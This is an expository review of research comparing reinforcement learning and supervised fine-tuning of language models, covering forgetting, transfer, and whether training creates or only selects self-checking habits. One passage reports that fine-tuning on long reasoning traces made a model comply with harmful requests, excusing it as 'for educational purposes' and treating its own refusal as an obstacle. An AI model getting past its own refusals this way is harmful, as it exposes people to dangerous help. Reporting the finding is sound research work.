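Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly half the time. Most of its correct answers are short and a few are long. Training then raises its accuracy to 90% in one of two ways (the numbers are invented):

| Kind of answer | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 45% | 81% | 9% |
| Correct and long | 5% | 9% | 81% |
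| Wrong | 50% | 10% | 10% |

RL rewards correct answers whatever their length. In the ideal case, short and long correct answers become more likely by the same factor, so the model becomes more accurate and keeps its style. If the teacher in SFT always writes long answers, every example trains the model to write long answers, and the model loses its own short correct answers along with its wrong ones.

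KL divergence measures how far a set of probabilities has moved. It is the sum over all outcomes of p × ln(p / q), where p is the old probability and q the new one. For the RL column, this is 0.45 × ln(0.45 / 0.81) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.09) + 0.50 × ln(0.50 / 0.10) = 0.51. For the SFT column, it is 1.39. Both models are equally accurate, so the extra 0.88 comes entirely from the change of style among the correct answers. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) gives the general formula, in which a model's KL divergence is the minimum required by its success rate, plus a penalty for any change in the relative probabilities among the correct answers and among the wrong ones.

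*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers gives the always-correct distribution closest to the original in KL divergence. It also proves that RL run to convergence reaches the closest such distribution the model can represent. The second proof assumes that any mixture of two distributions the model can represent is also one it can represent. Large networks don't satisfy this assumption, so the theorem explains why RL tends to find a solution close to the original model but doesn't guarantee that it will.

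Changing a model's style in one domain can harm its performance in others because the same weights produce all of its text. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyzes this effect in a very simple classifier. Even if every training example is correct, fitting the examples' style can shift the boundary between the classes, so that the classifier makes mistakes on inputs it used to classify correctly.

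Chen and colleagues simulated SFT and RL with bell curves and found that RL can preserve old knowledge better, contrary to the usual intuition about KL divergence. SFT minimises the divergence over the teacher's text, which should make a model spread out to cover everything. RL minimises it over the model's own text, which should make the model settle on one kind of answer and abandon the rest. When the model was a single curve that had to move to a new target, RL did lose slightly more of the overlap with the old position, 0.70 against SFT's 0.64. But when the model had two curves, one for old knowledge and one free to move, SFT lost 0.12 and RL lost almost nothing. They argue that a real language model is more like the second case, since it already holds many separate behaviours.

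### What moved inside the models

Huan and colleagues looked for this difference in their 14-billion-parameter models. They recorded each model's internal activity on test questions, reduced each layer's activity to the two directions in which it varied most (principal component analysis), and measured how far the average position had shifted from the base model's. On mathematics, the shift was 8.5 after RL, 19.2 after SFT on solutions with extended reasoning, and 21.4 after SFT on solutions without it.

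The RL model's word choices also stayed closer to the base model's. Its KL divergence from the base model was 0.084 on a mathematics test and 0.019 on IFEval, the test of following instructions, compared with 0.372 and 0.283 for SFT without extended reasoning. Huan and colleagues also checked where the base model would have ranked each token that a trained model wrote. The average shift in rank was 0.98 places under RL and 10.6 under SFT.

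The tokens that changed rank under RL were often logical connectives such as "But" and "So". In a puzzle about the weights of imaginary creatures, 15 tokens changed rank in the RL model's answer and 390 in an SFT model's. In a resignation email, the counts were 14 and 158, and the SFT model's changed tokens included "Wait" repeatedly. These counts exaggerate the contrast because longer answers have more tokens that can change, but the averages per token avoid this problem. Connectives mark where reasoning changes direction or continues to the next step, so RL may mainly have changed when the model takes a certain kind of step, though word counts alone can't establish this.

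The PCA figures explain the loss of ability less well than they first appear to. The shift on the non-reasoning tests was nearly the same for RL (36.9) and SFT with extended reasoning (38.2), yet that SFT model did far worse on those tests. The other SFT model shifted much more, by 113.7, but did somewhat better than the first SFT model. Shenfeld and colleagues also found internal activity to be a poor guide to forgetting. In a small test network, changes in activity explained 52% to 55% of the variation in forgetting, while KL divergence explained 96%.

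The size of the change in the weights seems to be no better an explanation. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares the same 14B models and reports that about 98% of the weights changed in each, by similar amounts. Those figures need some caution, because the paper also puts the number of changed weights at 1.44 billion, which can't be 98% of a 14-billion-parameter model. In addition, the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was 50 times as high for SFT as for RL in the training recipe it describes, and that should have produced larger changes.

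### Sampling matters more than the reward

Two differences between GRPO and SFT could explain why GRPO causes less forgetting. GRPO trains on the model's own text, and it makes wrong answers less likely. To separate these effects, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions with four methods. GRPO has both features and SFT has neither. 1–0 Reinforce trains only on the model's own correct answers, while SimPO learns from correct and incorrect answers written by other models. 1–0 Reinforce behaved like GRPO and SimPO behaved like SFT, so the lower forgetting came from training on the model's own text rather than from penalizing wrong answers.

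Results from the small test network show that training on a model's own text isn't strictly necessary to protect its other abilities. The network first learned to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It was then trained only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for any other, so many labellings were equally good. SFT on an arbitrary one made the network forget more about clothing than RL did. But when Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labelling closest to the network's existing predictions and used that for SFT, the network forgot less than under RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL.

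RL therefore protects old abilities because it tends to find a solution close to the original model. Training on a teacher's text can do the same if that text happens to be close to what the model would write. This fits the later finding of Huan and colleagues that on-policy training, with or without rewards, drives transfer. But on-policy training alone doesn't guarantee that a model stays close to the original. *Denser ≠ Better* analyses self-distillation, in which a model writes its own text but learns from a teacher version of itself that scores every token. If the teacher's mix of correct answers differs from the model's, the model drifts further than it needs to for the success rate it reaches.

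Chen and colleagues tested how recently a model must have written the text it trains on. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training began still caused more forgetting than RL for a similar gain. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially. Removing GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model made little difference, except for the Llama models trained on following instructions.

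The result for old answers is puzzling, because Shenfeld and colleagues' proof shows that those answers come from the closest distribution that is always correct. A likely reason is that the model learns the particular wording of a fixed sample of texts, along with whatever made them correct. The learning rate also matters. Chen and colleagues found that SFT needed a high learning rate to match RL on the trained task, and that a lower one reduced both the forgetting and the gain. Huan and colleagues compared the methods at learning rates that differed 50-fold, so both the method and the size of the updates changed.

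### How far closeness predicts forgetting

In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments with language models, KL divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. This is a fairly strong relationship, since they trained dozens of versions with different settings on mathematics, science questions and tool use. But they give no mechanism for it, and they tested no models close to the size of the leading ones.

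*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that models that had drifted further had forgotten more on one dataset, but on a biomedical dataset, further drift often went with less forgetting of how to follow instructions. Each correlation is based on only six models, so the results cast doubt on a general law that more drift goes with more forgetting, but don't refute it.

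*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward on an old task can fall by at most √(KL / 2). Here KL is the drift measured on that task over whole answers, which is the average divergence per token times the answer's length. With 0.0002 per token, a 100-token answer has a KL of 0.02, and the reward can fall by at most 0.10. With 0.02 per token, the KL is 2 and the limit is 1, so the proof doesn't rule out any fall. Huan and colleagues' RL model had drifted by about that much on IFEval, yet its score held up for reasons that this theory doesn't capture.

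RL can still cause forgetting. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks individual test problems and finds some, even within the trained domain, that a model could solve before RL but can't solve reliably afterwards. Mixing the model's earlier successes back into training, a form of replay, preserved more of its pass@128. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2026) also uses replay, to protect the general knowledge of models that learn to reason about images by RL. Including old material can help preserve earlier behaviour in SFT too. In the simplified theory of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), if a fifth of the SFT data shows the old behaviour, the best-fitting model assigns it a fifth of its probability.

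### Changed rules and separate skills

The slogan that RL generalises comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that can read images on two tasks and then changed a rule. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into a sum that makes 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In a street-navigation task, training used compass directions and the test used "left" and "right". The prompt stated the rule each time. The scores are percentages, for correct solutions in the card game and correct single steps in navigation:

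| Test with the changed rule | Start | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Most of the difference between RL and SFT comes from forgetting under SFT. In text navigation, RL raised the score by 11 points, while SFT lowered it by nearly 80. Much of that drop is probably due to answer format, since a model that keeps answering "north" when only "left" and "right" are allowed will score close to zero even if it can navigate well. These tests also involve very near transfer, because only one rule changes.

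RL's gain in the card game also depended on feedback. The model could submit an answer, read a checker's reply and try again. RL raised the score under the changed rule by 5.99 points when the model had up to ten rounds, but by only 0.48 points when it had one. So the model may have become better at using corrections, with little improvement in its first answer.

Chu and colleagues needed SFT as well as RL. Without SFT, the base model's answers rambled so much that none of the RL runs on the card game improved. After too much SFT, RL couldn't restore performance under the changed rule. The order and amount of each kind of training therefore matter, and most developers use both.

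Averages can also hide which skills a model keeps. Bai and colleagues separately tested calculation, enumeration (listing every case), simulation (following a process step by step), fact retrieval and diagnosis (finding an error in given reasoning). Scores stayed fairly even across the five skills under RL but were uneven under SFT. A 4B SFT model scored about three times as high as its base model in diagnosis on mathematics, but lower than the base in enumeration and simulation. The 14B SFT model scored lower than its base in calculation, simulation and fact retrieval.

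SFT improved a metacognitive behaviour but harmed execution and strategy. However, a diagnosis counted as correct only if it included an explicit self-check, which favours models that have learned to write "wait, let's recheck". The 14B models are the same ones Huan and colleagues trained, so these results add detail to the earlier finding but don't confirm it independently. Both methods transferred weakly to non-reasoning tasks.

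### SFT that transfers

The strongest evidence against a simple contrast comes from longer SFT. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems, with long solutions that a larger model had written and a program had checked. The table gives averages over three runs, with scores in percent:

| Passes through the data | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | IFEval (instructions) | Tokens per GPQA answer |
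|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| ¼ | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 55.3 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 8 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

After a quarter of a pass through the training data, the model did poorly at programming, but it hadn't permanently lost its abilities, because they came back with more training on mathematics alone. Its science answers averaged 23,300 tokens, and the test cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, so many probably never reached a conclusion. The model had learned to reason at the same length as its teacher before it could make use of that length.

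Huan and colleagues trained their SFT model for about one and a half passes through its data. After that many passes, Ren and colleagues' model still scored below its starting level on IFEval, which supports the view that short runs make SFT look bad. But its programming score had already risen above its starting level, while the programming score of Huan and colleagues' SFT model was still below its own. Training length therefore explains only part of the difference.

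Training also needs good examples and a capable model. When Ren and colleagues trained on short human solutions of mixed quality to the same problems, the programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. With the long solutions, a 1.7B model gained little or got worse and kept writing at great length. Long solutions to Countdown, a toy arithmetic game, contain a lot of backtracking and checking but almost no mathematical knowledge, yet training on them raised the 14B model's score on MATH500 from 77.8% to 91.5%. They hardly helped InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model that is weaker at reasoning.

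Training on the long solutions also made the models less safe. The 14B model complied with harmful requests more often, and in 67.3% of its responses to such requests it used phrases like "for educational purposes" to justify complying. The figure was 31.0% after training on the same problems and answers without the reasoning, and 6.3% in the base model. These percentages are approximate because a program counted the responses by matching phrases. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to persist through obstacles and carried this habit over to harmful requests, where it treated its own refusal as another obstacle.

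They also ran GRPO on the same model and problems for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five tests of mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge, and the results on other abilities were mixed. However, the two methods used different amounts of computing power, and SFT had the benefit of a stronger model's solutions.

### What "RL generalises better" can mean

The best-supported version of the claim is that, for the same improvement on the trained task, a model that learns from its own current answers usually loses less of what it could already do. Several groups have found this in models of up to 14 billion parameters, mostly by comparing RL with fairly short SFT on another model's text. The reward isn't essential, since supervised training on fresh or well-chosen text gives much of the same protection.

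A teacher's text can still teach a model more than RL can. RL can only build on answers the model already gives now and then, while a teacher's text can show it a solution it would never have written. For strong enough models, that advantage can outweigh the early damage, as it did for Ren and colleagues.

Protection from forgetting can't explain gains in other domains, because a model that gets no further training forgets nothing and still doesn't get better at programming. The RL model improved at programming after practicing mathematics, so the practice must have strengthened something that programming also uses.

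## Whether self-checking comes from reinforcement learning or was there before

Checking one's own work is an obvious candidate for a habit that mathematics and programming share. A model might learn this habit during reinforcement learning, or it might already have picked it up in pretraining, from text on every subject. If the habit came from pretraining, broad transfer would be easier to explain, because training in one domain would only have to make an existing habit more common.

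### Four behaviours in a number game

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way on the game Countdown. The player combines given numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores, but after 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%.

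The researchers looked for four behaviours in the reasoning traces. Verification (comparing a result with what the problem requires) and backtracking (explicitly abandoning a failed approach) are metacognitive behaviours. Subgoal setting (picking an intermediate step to aim for) and backward chaining (reasoning from the target towards the given numbers) are reasoning strategies. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did, and more often than even a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Qwen verified and backtracked more as its accuracy rose, while Llama hardly did either at any point.

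Two models can differ in many ways, so Gandhi and colleagues changed Llama's habits directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that showed chosen behaviours, fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of them, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama matched or beat Qwen when the examples included backtracking. Its score stayed at 30% to 35% when the traces were empty or were filled with placeholder tokens to the same length, so extra room to write was not enough. Examples that showed the behaviours but ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

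When the examples had shown all four behaviours, reinforcement learning then made backtracking and verification more common, and subgoal setting and backward chaining rarer. But either of the latter two survived when the examples had paired it with backtracking alone. Whether a behaviour survives training seems to depend on which other behaviours the model has available.

The habits can also come from more general text. Gandhi and colleagues sorted mathematical web pages by whether they contained the four behaviours, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both groups as questions, thoughts and answers. They then continued pretraining two copies of Llama, each on 8.3 million tokens from one of the groups. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the copy trained on text rich in the behaviours matched Qwen, while the other improved little.

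These experiments are good evidence that a model's starting habits affect how much it gains from reinforcement learning. But they cover only one game, small models and short training, so they don't show that reinforcement learning can never create such habits. Llama also reached 30% with almost none of the behaviours, so some improvement is possible without them. The examples used to teach these habits don't have to come from a stronger model. *SkillFactory* rearranges a model's own samples into demonstrations of checking and retrying, and fine-tunes the model on those before reinforcement learning.

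### The case that training only selects

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They compared trained models with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual problems, allowing many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another run, reinforcement learning raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

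Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model solved each of 25 school problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them it wrote at least one sound solution. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

They also checked whether the base model would plausibly have written the trained model's solutions. Their measure was perplexity:

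perplexity = exp(−average over tokens of ln(probability of the token))

Low perplexity means that the base model assigns the text's tokens high probability on average. The trained model's solutions had perplexities as low as the base model's most typical answers. But the comparison used only two problems, and an average over a long text can obscure a single unlikely token. In a 1,000-token solution, one token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises the perplexity by less than 1%, and that token could be the one that starts a check.

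A second argument for selection comes from training with useless rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and varied what earned a reward. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| What earned a reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 | – |
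| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

A coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had whatever produced those gains. Shao and colleagues identify one source, the model's habit of reasoning in Python code, which it could not run. Before training, about 65% of its solutions contained code. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without code. After training on any of the flawed rewards, about 90% or more contained code. This explains only part of the gain. If both success rates had stayed the same, increasing the share of solutions with code from 65% to 90% would have raised accuracy from 49.4% to 57.6%, which is 8 of the 21 points gained with coin-toss rewards.

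In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues use GRPO's clipping rule to explain how random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction. With a clipping band of 0.2, training stops lowering the probability of a token that starts at 0.90 once it reaches 0.72, but the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens even more likely.

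Other researchers doubt that this is the main cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes two rival explanations. One is that the model had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports this explanation and reports that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark without such leaks. In Shao and colleagues' runs, scores on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, changed by −0.4 to +4.5 points with the weak and flawed rewards. The other explanation is that strong models of any family can gain from random rewards, and that the clipping bias is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) also proposes an explanation for the gains that doesn't depend on a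 leaked test.

Shao and colleagues found that flawed rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models, but the effect depends on the model's earlier training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training a version of OLMo-2 on "questions" made of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. When the prompt also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The model could not have learned mathematics from such questions, so the training must have brought out abilities it already had.

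Some of this might be possible without reinforcement learning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat its base model when the base model gets a few worked examples in the prompt.

### Rebuilding a trained model inside its base

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the selection view more directly. They grouped the sentences in a trained model's traces by the accompanying internal activity, which gave 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as verifying a result. For each kind, they found a direction that, when added to the base model's internal activity, makes the base model take that kind of step. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the trained model processes the same text. Where the two would choose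 different next tokens, the trained model's activity determines which direction to add.

If the hybrid does as well as the trained model, then the base model already had the necessary kinds of step and lacked only the timing. These are the results on MATH500, in percent:

| Training | Size | Base | Hybrid | Trained | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 0.5B | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95 |
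| RL only | 1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83 |
| RL only | 7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50 |
| RL only | 32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
| SFT on a teacher's traces | 1.5B | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6 |
| SFT on a teacher's traces | 32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |
| SFT, then RL | 32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14 |

Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained only with RL, and about 11% for models whose training included SFT. Most of the RL hybrids were steered on only 5% to 12% of their tokens. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL teaches a model when to use the kinds of reasoning step it already has, while SFT on a teacher's traces teaches it new kinds.

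The 76% average overstates the case for larger models. On MATH500 and a second test of the same type, the 7B and 32B hybrids recovered only about half the gap. The rest of the gap could come from better execution, new kinds of step or limits of the method. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figures for SFT may partly reflect how well they could find the directions. Since most developers now use SFT before RL, the row for the model that had both is probably the closest to current practice.

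### Problems the base model doesn't solve

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) tried this with a small model and a wide mix of tasks. It reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The starting model had already learned long reasoning from a stronger model, so the comparison was not with a raw base model.

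Evidence of this kind requires many attempts. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that trained 7B to 9B models were clearly ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, but it stopped at 16 attempts. Yue and colleagues' trained models were often still ahead at that point too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) tested up to 256 attempts, and its trained models scored higher than the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Its method finds problems at or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, adds guidance from a teacher, and then uses RL to consolidate what the model has learned. The new reasoning may have come from the teacher, so the result doesn't show that rewards alone can produce it.

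*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial tasks so the researchers could control everything the model had seen. RL raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were hard but still within reach. The model also had to have learned the basic operations before RL. This could explain much of the disagreement, because a model has little to gain from problems it can already solve and gets no reward on those it never solves.

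Work on pretraining also suggests that RL depends on what the model learned earlier. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), 8B models needed a trillion tokens of pretraining before they began to combine two facts without writing out the steps, even in the simplest form. Fine-tuning could not add missing basic skills unless it ran about as long as pretraining had. NVIDIA's *Front-Loading Reasoning* reports that adding reasoning data to pretraining gave a model a 9.3% average lead after SFT, which grew to 19% after RL.

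In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to see which choices RL makes more likely. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, used SFT to teach them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then trained them by RL on puzzles, with a reward only if every move was correct. Because a chess position has a limited number of legal moves, the researchers could estimate each move's probability before and after RL, averaging over 128 reasoning traces.

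On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's three most probable. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that was already likely. In a model with 50 million parameters, a uniform sharpening of the original move probabilities accounted for only 17% of the change. Pass@1 rose substantially, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models and sometimes fell slightly.

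This rules out the simplest version of the selection view, in which RL just exaggerates every existing preference, but not the version that Yue and colleagues defend. A move with a 4% chance will appear at least once in 128 independent attempts 99.5% of the time, so by their standard the model could already find it. But if a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, the model will solve it only about once in 16,000 attempts. If training raises the chance of each move to 50%, the model will solve it about once in eight. A model might therefore learn the separate moves on easier puzzles and then solve a long one that had been practically out of reach. This is only a calculation, and Shen and colleagues did not test it.

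Their comparison also starts after SFT, when the model had already seen worked puzzles. With the same amount of RL, models that had been better at predicting human games before SFT did better on the puzzles, and those pretrained on more data improved faster. A 1B language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

### Learning when to check

RL could still teach a base model something even if the model already has every behaviour involved in self-checking. Suppose a model's first answer is right 60% of the time. Whenever it writes "wait", it starts again, with the same 60% chance of success. If it writes "wait" at random in 38% of its attempts, its accuracy stays at 60%. Now suppose it writes "wait" after 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. That also comes to 38% of attempts, but its accuracy rises to 77%. The model has no new behaviours and writes "wait" just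 as often, but it has learned to recognise when something is wrong, which is monitoring in Nelson and Narens's sense.

Pass@k is a poor way to detect whether a model has learned to check its own work, because it picks out a successful attempt using the known correct answer, which a user doesn't have. A model that learns to reject its own bad attempts brings its pass@1 closer to its pass@k but doesn't necessarily raise pass@k, which fits what Yue and colleagues found. Their result would also fit a model that took one good path more often and never checked anything, so it doesn't show which of the two happened.

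Venhoff and colleagues' control experiments give better evidence that timing matters. For their 1.5B and 32B RL models, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two tests. When they chose the kind of step at random, recovery fell to 20–28%. When they applied the pushes at random positions, the 32B hybrid recovered 28% and the 1.5B hybrid did worse than its base model. So the base models had usable kinds of step but gained much less when the steps came at the wrong moments.

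Two other studies are consistent with this. During RL, Shen and colleagues' chess models became more likely to choose the best of the moves they had considered. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) used simple classifiers to measure how much useful information a model's internal state holds before it starts reasoning. Post-training improved the classifiers' accuracy by less than 5% at nearly every stage, although the models' written answers improved a lot. Most of the improvement therefore seems to arise while the model is reasoning.

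It is less clear how far a model's sense of when to check its work carries over to other domains, since noticing an error often takes knowledge of the subject. Venhoff and colleagues tested their hybrids only on mathematics, and they say their categories of reasoning steps lean towards it. A direct test of transfer would use the timing a model learned in mathematics to steer a base model through questions in another field, such as law.

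### Why counting checks is not enough

Studies of self-checking usually have another language model count behaviours in the traces. The counts depend on the rules, so figures from different papers are hard to compare. Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini count every distinct occurrence of each behaviour, while *Critique-GRPO* (2025) looks for six behaviours and counts each at most once per answer. A trace with ten checks therefore scores ten under the first rule and one under the second, and only the first rule favours long answers. *AALC* (2025) counts enumeration in place of backward chaining, on the grounds that enumeration is more relevant to mathematics.

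Counting written checks can also miss those a model makes without writing them down. Early in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried combinations until it found the right one, without commenting on the failures. It must still have been comparing its results with the target somehow, but the count would have fallen.

The opposite error is to count a phrase as self-checking when it has no effect on the reasoning. A model can pick up such phrases by imitation. In the Countdown experiment, Llama learned to write checks from wrong-answer examples, even though the checks in those examples had not led to correct solutions. Reinforcement learning could then favour the checks that happened to help.

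A trace can even contradict the decision that follows it. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, another study of chess, a model first learned to name the best move directly and then went through RL. It played well, but its written reasoning was inconsistent with the moves it chose. Counting checks in that reasoning would reveal little about how the model picked its moves.

A more informative test would be to delete or alter a check and see whether the final answer changes. Another would be to compare how often a model revises wrong answers with how often it revises right ones. In the invented example, both versions of the model write "wait" equally often, but only the useful version revises wrong answers more often than right ones.

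## Reasoning habits carried from puzzles and games to mathematics

If reinforcement learning strengthens general habits such as checking, practice on puzzles or games should improve a model's mathematics even when the practice includes no mathematics. Several groups have tested this since 2025. Their models already knew a good deal of mathematics from earlier training, so the experiments can show whether habits from puzzles help a model use the mathematics it knows, but not whether it can learn mathematics from puzzles.

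### From logic puzzles to olympiad problems

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a version of the open model OLMo3-7B that had learned to follow instructions through SFT but had never been through RL. They used four logic puzzles, Bridges, Pattern, Undead and Galaxies. In Bridges, for example, the player joins numbered islands with the right number of bridges. The model couldn't solve any of the puzzles at first, so RL would have had almost no successes to reinforce. The researchers therefore began with SFT on correct solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek Reasoner, then used RL on the same kinds of puzzle, with a variant of GRPO that handles very long attempts better.

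The main test was OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems, with 32 attempts at each. To see what had changed, the researchers cut the reasoning traces into passages of roughly 80 to 250 tokens and trained a small model to label each passage with one of nine operations. These include computing, checking, hypothesising (making a tentative claim in order to test it) and backtracking. They also measured chain depth, the longest unbroken run of passages that set up notation, compute or check. The last three columns are averages per trace on OlymMATH-Hard:

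| Stage | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@32 (%) | Hypothesising passages | Backtracking passages | Chain depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 1.5 | 16 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.4 |
| After SFT | 2.7 | 23 | 2.02 | 0.41 | 3.2 |
| After SFT and ordinary RL | 2.8 | 29 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| After SFT and RL with a novelty bonus | 3.2 | 36 | 1.20 | 0.41 | 4.1 |

SFT introduced the habits. Before it, the average trace on these problems had fewer than three passages and almost no checking. Afterwards it had about 20 passages, four of them checks, even though every solution the model had imitated was for a puzzle. The model also adjusted its mix of habits to the subject, with backtracking making up 11% of its passages on puzzles and 1% on mathematics.

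On easier mathematics, most of the gain came from SFT. Pass@1 on AIME 2025 rose from 9.4% to 27.0% with SFT, then to 29.6% with ordinary RL. As with Ren and colleagues' long Countdown solutions, habits carried over between domains through imitation. The teacher model is also good at mathematics, so its puzzle solutions may contain habits it first learned from mathematics.

### More checking, less changing course

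On OlymMATH-Hard, RL increased computing passages from 4.6 to 8.1 per trace and checks from 4.0 to 5.6, and the model linked them into chains about twice as long. Hypothesising fell by 70% and backtracking by 80%. On the training puzzles, both fell by at least 95% within 20 training steps, while accuracy rose.

Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to recognise the right approach to these puzzles, so exploring alternatives took effort but rarely changed the result. Hard mathematics is different because the first approach often fails. The way RL assigns credit could add to the problem. A model mostly backtracks when something has already gone wrong, so backtracking may be more common in failed attempts even if it makes an attempt more likely to succeed. RL would then make backtracking rarer. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, RL on Countdown made backtracking more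 common, perhaps because that game usually takes several tries.

One pair of traces from the study illustrates the longer chains. The problem is to find the range of 1/x² − y/x when x² − y² = 4. Both models substitute t = y/x, which turns the expression into (1 − 4t − t²)/4 with t between −1 and 1, and both correctly answer that the expression takes every value between −1 and 1. The SFT model stops after one argument about the range. The RL model also tests particular values of t. At t = −0.99 it gets 1.245, which would refute its answer, but it declares the result consistent. The true value is 0.995, so the model had miscalculated, and ignoring the apparent contradiction did no harm in this case.

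The RL model checks more often but rarely changes course as a result, so in Nelson and Narens's terms it does more monitoring and less control.

### A bonus for unusual solutions

To keep the lost habits alive, the researchers changed the reward. Ordinary RL gives every fully correct solution the same reward, so the model's most common route to an answer tends to crowd out the others. The new version adds a bonus for correct solutions that the SFT model would have found surprising:

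surprise = average of the 100 largest values of −ln(probability of the token under the SFT model)

z = (surprise − mean surprise of the correct attempts) / their standard deviation, limited to between −2 and 2

reward = ordinary reward + 0.1 × z

Suppose four attempts at a puzzle are correct, each with an ordinary reward of 1, and their surprise scores are 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and 4.9. Their rewards become 0.92, 0.94, 0.97 and 1.17. Wrong attempts get no bonus, so the model can't earn it by writing odd text. The formula uses only the 100 most surprising tokens because most of the other 25,000 or so are predictable in any solution, and the average over the whole text hardly varies between correct solutions. The SFT model stays frozen so that the measure of surprise doesn't change during training.

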